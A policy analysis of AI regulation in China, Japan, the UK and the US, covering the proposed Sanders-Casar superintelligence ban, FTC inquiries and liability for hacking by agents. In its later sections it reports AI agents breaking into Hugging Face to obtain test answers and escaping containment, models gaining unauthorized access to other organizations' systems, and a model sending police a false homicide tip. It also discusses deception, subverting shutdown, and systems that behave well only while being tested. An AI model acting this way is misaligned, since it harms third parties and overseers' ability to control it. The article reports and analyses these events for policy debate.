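China strictly regulates the content that AI services give the public, but its rules on catastrophic danger are mostly voluntary. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Providers must register with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. They must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. China has since added binding rules on labeling AI-generated content and on human-like chat services.

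A model that is very good at designing viruses could still pass this assessment, and a harmless one could fail it for political reasons. But the procedure gives officials a point before release where they can stop a model, which most governments lack. The officials could add a test for weapons knowledge without creating a new system.

China's official documents that discuss weapons and loss of control are not binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency team updated in September 2025, covers both. The same committee's emergency guidelines sort incidents into four severity levels and advise companies on how to prepare and respond. In February 2025, the national emergency plan put AI security on a monitoring list along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

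The most detailed thresholds come from outside government. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. If a model approaches a yellow line for hacking or biology, its developer adds safeguards and oversight. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop further development. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

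Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in 2025. They promised to assess models before release, but they don't have to publish the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing what it found. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that regulators require both catastrophic-risk tests and company safety frameworks. Its authors, most of whom work at Chinese universities, think this would fit China's existing emergency system, which already requires preparation and early warning for other disasters.

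### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The government has more influence as a customer. Its 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and after a major update. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the guideline, although a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

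The United Kingdom has one of the strongest government testing teams, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. It published a report in December 2025 that drew on tests of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). But the institute tests only models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a company fix what it finds.

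This arrangement has worked because the leading developers want the institute's help and the good publicity. A company would have the strongest reason to stop cooperating if its model were unusually dangerous and a competitor were about to launch. The EU is in the opposite position, with strong legal powers but testing expertise it is still acquiring.

### Comparing many countries at once

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Five researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to July 30, 2026. They recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they completed a search and found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each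 jurisdiction.

They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects. Many of these documents require or recommend a test without specifying what result counts as a failure. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that tests AI, only the EU had given that body power to act on its findings.

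The survey also counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 applied to a use of AI, 24 to a capability and 13 to a harmful outcome. Regulators can test for a banned capability before release, but they usually discover a banned use only after somebody has tried it. None of the prohibitions stated the level of capability at which it would take effect. Countries addressed even the same danger in incompatible ways. To address loss of control, New South Wales asks government agencies to check for kill switches and limits on self-replication, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.

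The rules were weakest on incident reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, and no provider outside the EU had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Kenya, Brazil and Nigeria had drafted stricter bills on general-purpose AI but had not passed them by July.

The researchers acknowledge that the EU's strong results deserve some caution, because the study's categories are based partly on the EU AI Act. They also left out defense and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on weapons and hacking. They used AI-assisted translation for Korean and several other languages, although experts reviewed differences between versions.

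The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organization, used a different method and found a similar weakness. Its November 2026 report rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using information public by August 31. Sixteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and only five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. Contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign researchers. The scores depend on the team's judgment of what counts as stable, and the organization presents them as a guide to gaps rather than a ranking.

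Prabhakar and colleagues score eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China, with a method that both other studies could use. They assess each government's whole collection of laws, guidance and funding programs, and tie every score to a particular provision so that readers can check it. They record legal force separately so that a long voluntary guide doesn't look stronger than a short law. Like the other two studies, theirs rates written policy, so it would miss unwritten pressure of the kind the Japanese expert described.

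## Superintelligence as a prohibited capability

Most of the laws and bills so far let a company build a dangerous model as long as it manages the danger. For example, a developer can sell a model that can break into computer networks if it tests the model, describes its safeguards and reports what goes wrong. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make some models illegal to build, however good their safeguards.

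A ban depends much more on its definition than a reporting duty does. An overly broad definition in a reporting law leads some companies to file unnecessary reports, while in a ban that carries a prison sentence it could send an engineer to prison over a harmless system.

### Two bills, two uses of one term

Hawley's S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence so that the government can study it. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, the definition has three elements: the system can operate on its own for long periods, its cognitive performance is superhuman across domains, and it could modify itself to get around human control. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives a lower threshold for the second element, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains. The Energy Department would help Congress assess the risk of such systems and propose ways to oversee them, possibly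 including nationalization. A vague definition does little harm here, because the worst likely result is that the government studies a system that turns out to be ordinary.

Sanders and Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system meets the bill's definition if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

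The sponsors narrowed the definition between their announcement on September 3 and the introduction of the bill on September 23. They changed "match or exceed" to "exceeds", and "a broad range of domains or tasks" to most of them. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental work, and a model beats people at 30, equals them at 40 and loses at 30. The early summary would probably have covered this model, since it matches or exceeds people at 70 kinds of work, but the introduced definition would not, since the model exceeds them at only 30.

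The change in wording matters for models that already exist. Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, and the early summary defined superintelligence in almost exactly the same way. If GPT-6 Astra does count as AGI, the ban described in that summary would have covered it. The bill as introduced sets the threshold for superintelligence somewhat above AGI.

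Definitions from outside Congress set a higher bar for superintelligence than either bill does. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes one from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* quotes another from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

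| Definition | Compared with people, the system must | Across | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Match or exceed them | Most domains | It must also work alone for long periods and be potentially able to modify itself to escape control |
| Sanders-Casar summary, September 3 | Match or exceed them, or be easy to modify so that it does | A broad range of domains or tasks | Being able to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
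| Sanders-Casar bill, as introduced | Exceed them | Most domains or tasks | Being able to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |
| Future of Life Institute | "Significantly outperform all humans" | "Essentially all cognitive tasks" | None |
| Bostrom | "Greatly" exceed them | "Virtually all domains of interest" | None |

President Trump has made the term "superintelligence" more confusing by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His usage covers all AI, even spam filters, so a statute that bans superintelligence can't rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

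### A model that is brilliant for an hour

Suppose a model beats most people at most written tasks, such as answering medical questions or summarizing contracts, but usually fails at projects that take a person a month. Whether it exceeds human performance in "most" tasks depends on how a court counts the tasks.

A test might have 900 written tasks that take a person one hour each and 100 projects that take 160 hours each. A model might beat people at 850 of the written tasks and 5 of the projects. A prosecutor would count tasks, of which the model wins 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5 percent. The company's lawyers would count hours of human work, of which the model wins 1,650 out of 16,900, or just under 10 percent.

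The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a mediocre contract-writing model can outperform the average adult and still do worse than any competent lawyer. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by comparing the system with "all humans". None of the public descriptions of the Sanders-Casar bill specify a comparison group.

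S. 2938 handles this model better because its definition also requires the system to work alone for long periods, which the model can't do. Sanders and Casar could add the same requirement.

Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence, and cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps. But their strengths are already well beyond most people's. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, improved a related mathematical bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence of ability in most other domains.

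The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is even harder to test, because officials can't let a system attempt it. They would have to infer the ability from smaller ones, such as writing malware or planning over several months. A model that designs deadly viruses when a scientist asks wouldn't clearly qualify, because the definition requires a system to be able to carry out such a plan as well as make it.

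### The precursor traits

The bill would apply long before anyone had to settle these questions, because it also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. The introduced text of S. 5493, as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The list begins with a "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it also includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders listed among the banned abilities when it announced the bill.

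Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even for internal use. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply well beyond the companies that train models. For example, a university that downloaded a capable hacking model to study its weaknesses would be breaking the law by keeping the file.

Several models from 2026 would probably fail the hacking test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

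The research trait is just as easy to meet. The sponsors state in their release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, argues that by this account the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier labs build today. He cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI helped with the research. He writes that people could dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill also sets no minimum for how much research a system must automate. A coding assistant that runs experiments overnight automates part of AI research, and so, in a sense, does a much older program that tries out different training settings.

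Deception is the broadest trait if a court reads it literally, because any chatbot that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans.

Schlangen treats the effect on current systems as a flaw, but the sponsors seem to want at least some of it. Casar said in the release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities". Since the new department would supervise the removal of such capabilities, a company might be able to keep its model if it removed the prohibited ones. That would be difficult, because the skill a model uses to find and fix a flaw in hospital software is mostly the same skill it would use to exploit the flaw. Removing it could ruin the model's ability to program.

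The ban's reach depends heavily on whether safeguards can make a model legal. Roll Call and Reason both describe the ban as covering systems that "display" a trait. If a model can hack but reliably refuses to, a developer would argue that it doesn't display the trait. The department could point out that the first item on the list is about "capacity", which refusals don't remove.

In the early summary by Sanders and Casar, the ban on superintelligence covered any system that "can easily be modified" to show the banned capabilities. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can often remove its refusals with a little extra training, so the company could not have used those refusals as a defense. The phrase could also cover a weak model that becomes much stronger when connected to better software. The sponsors' later release does not mention systems that are easy to modify.

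A better list would set a threshold for each trait. For example, being able to break into a well-defended network without help is a much more sensible threshold for a crime than being able to hack at all.

### The pause and the new department

The temporary pause on advanced AI above a compute threshold would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend on politics. If the Senate took eight months to confirm a secretary and the department then took a year to write its rules, the pause would last at least 20 months. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing people who would approve weak rules quickly.

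After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval for each release. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

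Critics on the right doubt that the government could do this well. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* cites fiscal year 2025 losses of $9 billion at the Postal Service and $598 million at Amtrak, but concedes that these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. They are weak evidence, since neither organization reviews dangerous technology. The article's worry about politics is more serious. A cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire at will, would decide which companies could train an advanced model. A president could use that power to reward a friendly company or punish one that had refused to work with the military.

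### Twenty years in prison

People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could also force companies to dissolve and stop doing business permanently, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

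Courts usually find somebody reckless if they knew about a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Suppose an engineer is partway through a training run when a test shows that the model's hacking ability is rising fast. If she continues and the finished model can break into networks, she may have been reckless even though she never wanted a hacking model. Requiring proof of intent would make the ban nearly useless in such cases, because developers rarely set out to build the abilities that worry the sponsors.

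But recklessness would be very easy to prove with a list of traits this broad. Every leading developer has published warnings that its models could become good at hacking or biology, so a prosecutor could show that its staff knew about the risk. Careful companies would have written down the most evidence against themselves, and some might respond by testing less.

Dissolving a company also poses a practical problem, because its assets normally go to its creditors, and a frontier developer's most valuable asset may be the weights of the illegal model. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and would have to finish before bankruptcy proceedings began.

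### Whether people could control such a system

Supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, wrote that companies "can't even align or control their AIs today" and that future systems will be harder to understand. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, estimated that if an unrestrained race continues, the chance of losing control within a few decades is well above 50 percent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people may lose control of superintelligence.

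These numbers are personal judgments, and other informed people give very different ones. Support from people inside the industry still deserves some weight, since they could lose their jobs under a ban. The Associated Press names two current employees who endorsed the bill, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for an international treaty to ban it, rejects the scenario as science fiction with no basis in the technology. Rafizadeh objects that people evolved to compete for power and status, and that a machine with a different history need not want either.

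The break-in at Hugging Face is a good answer to Rafizadeh. OpenAI's agents had no apparent interest in status. They broke into other people's computers to get the answers to a test. An agent can cause trouble while pursuing almost any goal if it is capable enough and its instructions don't rule out harmful methods. However, OpenAI was able to contain the July agents once it noticed them, and the International AI Safety Report judges that current systems lack the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control. The argument for a ban therefore also depends on control getting harder as capability grows. This is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it for future systems.

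Mark Zuckerberg, Wang's boss, has the same worry but proposes the opposite policy. In an essay quoted by Gizmodo, he argues that the safest approach to superintelligence is to "distribute it widely" so that everybody can direct it. This would help with one of Kokotajlo's fears, that a handful of people would command the most powerful systems in history. It would not help with his main fear, that nobody could control such a system, because distributing it would only create more uncontrollable systems.

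### Whether anyone could prove control in advance

A regulator could allow superintelligence on condition that the developer first proves it safe. Supporters of a ban reply that no such proof is available. A good test result isn't proof, because a system smart enough to be dangerous may also be smart enough to behave well during the test.

The sponsors add that companies can't be the judges of their own systems' risks. In their September 3 release, they quote earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, along with a similar 2023 promise by Anthropic. They claim that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had just restricted Astra's hacking abilities, although it was also about to sell access to the model's other capabilities.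 Casar said that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

The best objection comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. He would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people know much more about regulation and about making AI do what they intend. If the problem is that nobody can prove today that they could control a superintelligence, the law should expire or change when somebody can.

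The sponsors could answer that Congress can repeal a "permanent" ban. But repeal takes both chambers and the president, and by then a whole department would exist to enforce the ban. Requiring Congress to vote on the ban again every five years would address most of Marcus's objection without letting companies decide when the danger had passed.

### What a mistake would cost

The strongest reason for a ban is that Congress can repeal it if it turns out to be unnecessary, while nobody could reverse the loss of human control. Sanders relies on this argument when he answers the charge of alarmism. He told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

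Persuasion replies that delay also causes irreversible harm. The same AI that could design a deadly virus might produce a universal vaccine, and people could die waiting for it. The AI might also help people deal with climate change or an asteroid.

The disagreement depends on how much of the risk a ban would remove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year but has a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss from building it is 400 million lives, as many as it would save in 40 years. If a ban removed the whole risk, a 40-year delay would just about be worth it, even without counting future generations. But if the ban only cut the risk from 5 percent to 4, because somebody else would build the system anyway, it would save an expected 80 million lives and justify a delay of only 8 years.

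The bill's broad list of traits weakens its case. Casar wants medical breakthroughs to continue, but designing a vaccine takes much of the knowledge needed to design a virus, so a strict reading of the weapons trait could ban a model that helps design vaccines.

### Foreign competition

The "somebody else" in most of these arguments is China. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

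The sponsors reply that they want an agreement too. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on a treaty banning superintelligence and would use export controls to slow other countries down. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan was smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, and work out a nuclear treaty.

The comparison with the 1987 missile agreement only partly supports Sanders's case. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy missiles on both sides, and inspectors could count them. Sanders's bill would stop American developers before negotiations began. Training runs are also harder for inspectors to find than missiles, though they need large data centers that use a lot of electricity.

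Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, a pause of a year or so might do the country little harm, and it could show China that the American offer was serious. A permanent ban is much riskier, because any lead would eventually disappear. The sponsors could reduce that risk by letting the pause start immediately and making the permanent ban conditional on a treaty that China had also signed.

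## Consumer protection compared with safety regulation

Most law that affects AI companies takes a consumer-protection approach. It treats AI as a product or service and applies when a company offers it to a person and then misleads or injures that person. A safety-oriented approach treats a capability itself as a public danger that developers and governments should find and contain before harm occurs. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would treat a model as a danger to everybody, even if nobody had bought or used it.

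The table compares the two, with the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, as the main example of safety regulation.

| Question | Consumer protection | Safety regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Buyers and users, and sometimes bystanders | The public, including people who never use AI |
| What triggers it? | A false claim, an unfair practice, a defect or an injury | A model's size, a dangerous capability or a critical safety incident |
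| When does it act? | Usually after a sale, and often after an injury | From the start of training |
| Does it reach internal use? | Rarely | Yes, under the FRONTIER Act |
| What must somebody prove? | That the company misled people, acted unreasonably or sold something defective, and usually that this caused harm | That the developer broke a duty, such as a reporting deadline |
| Who enforces it? | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and injured people | The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
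| What is the remedy? | Compensation, refunds, orders to change a practice, some fines | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and suspension of a model in an emergency |

Only the consumer side reliably compensates the injured person. The FRONTIER Act's fines would go to the government.

### Consumer laws and proposals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

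Congress has passed few laws specific to AI. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one of the federal AI bills it tracks, a selected group, as enacted. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

The GUARD Act, which Hawley and senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, is still a bill. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and create new crimes for companies whose AI for minors solicits or produces sexual content (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, already requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. China has binding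 rules on human-like chat services, and a December 2025 draft of those rules would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide.

The AI LEAD Act, another bill, would let people sue in federal court when an AI system injures them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes these suits as product-liability claims, like those over faulty cars and drugs. Developers could be liable for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. A company that misused or altered someone else's system could also be liable, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

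Colorado has weakened its AI law. The 2024 version required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Gov. Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Notice can help a rejected job applicant discover that AI was involved, but testing does much more to prevent an unfair rejection.

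The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, is only a request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Associated Press lists its main requests as protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI. None of these five requests is about weapons, hacking by models or loss of control.

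Two days earlier, Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. It would create product-liability claims like those in the AI LEAD Act and give chatbot companies a duty of care toward users. Breaking that duty would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains.

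### A companion chatbot that injures a teenager

Suppose a company advertises a companion chatbot as safe for teenagers. A 15-year-old tells it every night that he wants to hurt himself, the chatbot encourages him, and he is badly injured.

Under consumer law, the FTC could argue that the advertisement was deceptive. It could also argue that the service was unfair, since the injury was serious and a 15-year-old couldn't reasonably have avoided it. The boy's family could sue under state law, though the company might reply that a chatbot isn't a product or that something else caused the injury.

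The AI LEAD Act would settle the first of those arguments in the family's favor by classifying AI systems as products. The family could then try to prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as a chatbot that stops the conversation and offers a crisis line. The company could still dispute what caused the harm. Under the GUARD Act, the company couldn't have offered the companion to a minor at all, so the family wouldn't have to prove that its design was defective.

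The FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing for the family. The chatbot might run on a model too small for the bill to cover. Even if the model were large enough, one injury falls far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe. At most, the family's lawyers might find something useful in the developer's published report on the model's intended uses and restrictions.

### An unreleased model that breaks into a network

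The break-in at Hugging Face is the reverse case. Just Security notes that the models included a prototype OpenAI meant only for internal use, and that they attacked innocent third parties even though the company had tried to contain them.

Most deception claims would fail because nobody had bought the prototype, no customer was using it, and Hugging Face hadn't relied on anything OpenAI said about it. Unfairness is a little broader because it doesn't require a sale. The FTC has brought unfairness cases against data brokers that the affected consumers had never dealt with. But the FTC would still have to show a substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim was a company. Its case would be much stronger if the agents had copied personal data belonging to Hugging Face's users.

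Product-liability law can protect bystanders. A pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed can sue the carmaker without having bought the car. But part of the AI LEAD Act covers unreasonably dangerous defects present "at the time of deployment", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. OpenAI could argue that it never deployed a prototype still under test.

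Some lawyers think state consumer law could reach further. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told MLex (2026) that state laws against unfair and deceptive practices are a promising way to respond to the break-in, perhaps through a false-advertising case. The Republican attorneys general of Alabama and 14 other states have told OpenAI to preserve documents because it may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws.

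A false-advertising case might work if OpenAI had promised customers better security than it provided, but it would penalize OpenAI for the advertising, not for the break-in. A company that truthfully warned customers that its test agents sometimes escape would have a good defense, even if its agents did more damage than OpenAI's.

Safety regulation addresses the break-in much better than consumer protection does. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would probably have required OpenAI to report a loss of control, whether or not a consumer was involved. However, the bill would not have compensated Hugging Face for its losses.

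### What the FTC inquiry can and cannot do

On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The agency had not said whether it had found a violation or what action might follow, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

In October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that, according to an Axios source, the agency is seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and statements about privacy, and plans to question top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies promised with what they did.

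Congress has passed no law requiring developers to report agents that escape, so the FTC may learn through its subpoenas about incidents that no other federal agency knows about. It could also get lasting changes through a settlement. Its privacy settlements commonly last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A similar settlement with OpenAI could require outside checks on how the company contains its agents, but it would bind only OpenAI.

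The inquiry could lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But for a first violation of the general ban, the FTC usually has to obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company violates that order.

The FTC can't license frontier models or set a capability threshold for the industry. If a company truthfully announced that its model could help someone make a pathogen, the FTC would struggle to call the announcement deceptive. It could argue that releasing the model was unfair, but it would have to show that the release was likely to injure consumers and weigh that injury against the model's benefits. Courts have little experience applying that standard to an attack that hasn't happened.

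Some harmful conduct affects people who are not consumers of the product. Engadget reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. The tip could have wasted officers' time or sent them to an innocent person's door, but neither the police nor that person was Anthropic's customer.

### Liability for hacking by agents

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, protects the owners of computers whether or not they are anyone's customers. Its intent requirement is hard to meet because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

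Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in, they would "read like a criminal indictment". But that substitution removes the legal problem, because courts can often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, while the law does not recognize software as having knowledge. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current statute for a charge.

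The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced on October 1, would hold people liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop the conduct, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

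This combines parts of both framings. The developer's duty comes from a hazardous capability, as in safety regulation, but the law applies only once someone causes or attempts harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they might. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could cite the sandbox as evidence that they were, while its opponents could respond that staff let the test continue after the alert of June 27.

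The phrase "had reason to know" matters because liability based only on actual knowledge would reward developers for not testing. The phrase means that a developer that skipped hacking tests could still be liable if similar models were known to hack. As with the superintelligence ban, testing would still create evidence against careful developers, so Congress should ensure that testing and reporting promptly counts in their favor.

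Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This would help people harmed by AI products they did not buy. The CLAIM Act would complement Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would fine developers but not compensate their victims.

Businesses that use agents could also be liable. Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent to collect overdue invoices, and the agent guesses a supplier's password and deletes the supplier's records. Under the Accountability Act, the firm's liability would depend largely on whether it had been reckless, for example by ignoring an earlier warning. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That clause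 couldn't normally stop the supplier from suing the provider, since the supplier never signed the contract, but the accounting firm might still have to pay for the damage. Under Blackburn's draft, contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

A bill from Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would combine consumer protection and safety regulation in a different way. It would direct the FTC, a consumer agency, to create independent bodies that vet companies selling AI agents, according to Axios. The vetting would happen before agents harmed anyone, though an agent that a developer never sold might escape it.

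### Whether existing law is enough

One argument against new safety laws is that courts can already make careless companies pay. Hacking victims could sue for negligence if the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that each break-in makes the next easier to foresee. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks repeated incidents might even satisfy the hacking law's knowledge requirement.

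Liability also reaches harms that the safety laws leave out. The FRONTIER Act's definition would probably miss ten separate $200 million attacks, but all ten victims could try to sue the developer, and judges wouldn't need to know how much compute it had used. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley doesn't claim to know whether AI threatens humanity's survival, and he wants to hold "the product makers accountable" instead of talking about the end of the world.

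The threat of lawsuits works best when the company can afford to pay damages. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. If a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk, the public should want the developer to buy it. A developer worried only about lawsuits wouldn't buy it, because the safeguard costs five times its expected loss.

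Victims also have to know whom to sue, and a small hospital might never discover which company's agent had entered its network. Safety laws can help by requiring developers to keep records and report incidents. Negligence law therefore works well when people can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, but for larger or better-hidden dangers, a government needs a way to act before a trial.

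### Whether safety laws neglect people already suffering harm

Critics from the other direction think catastrophic risk distracts lawmakers from people who need protection now. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* cites Senate testimony from parents whose children died after chatbots manipulated and abused them. No frontier law would have helped those parents much. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in June that state laws do "far more" for child safety and consumer protection than the Great American AI Act would, according to Roll Call.

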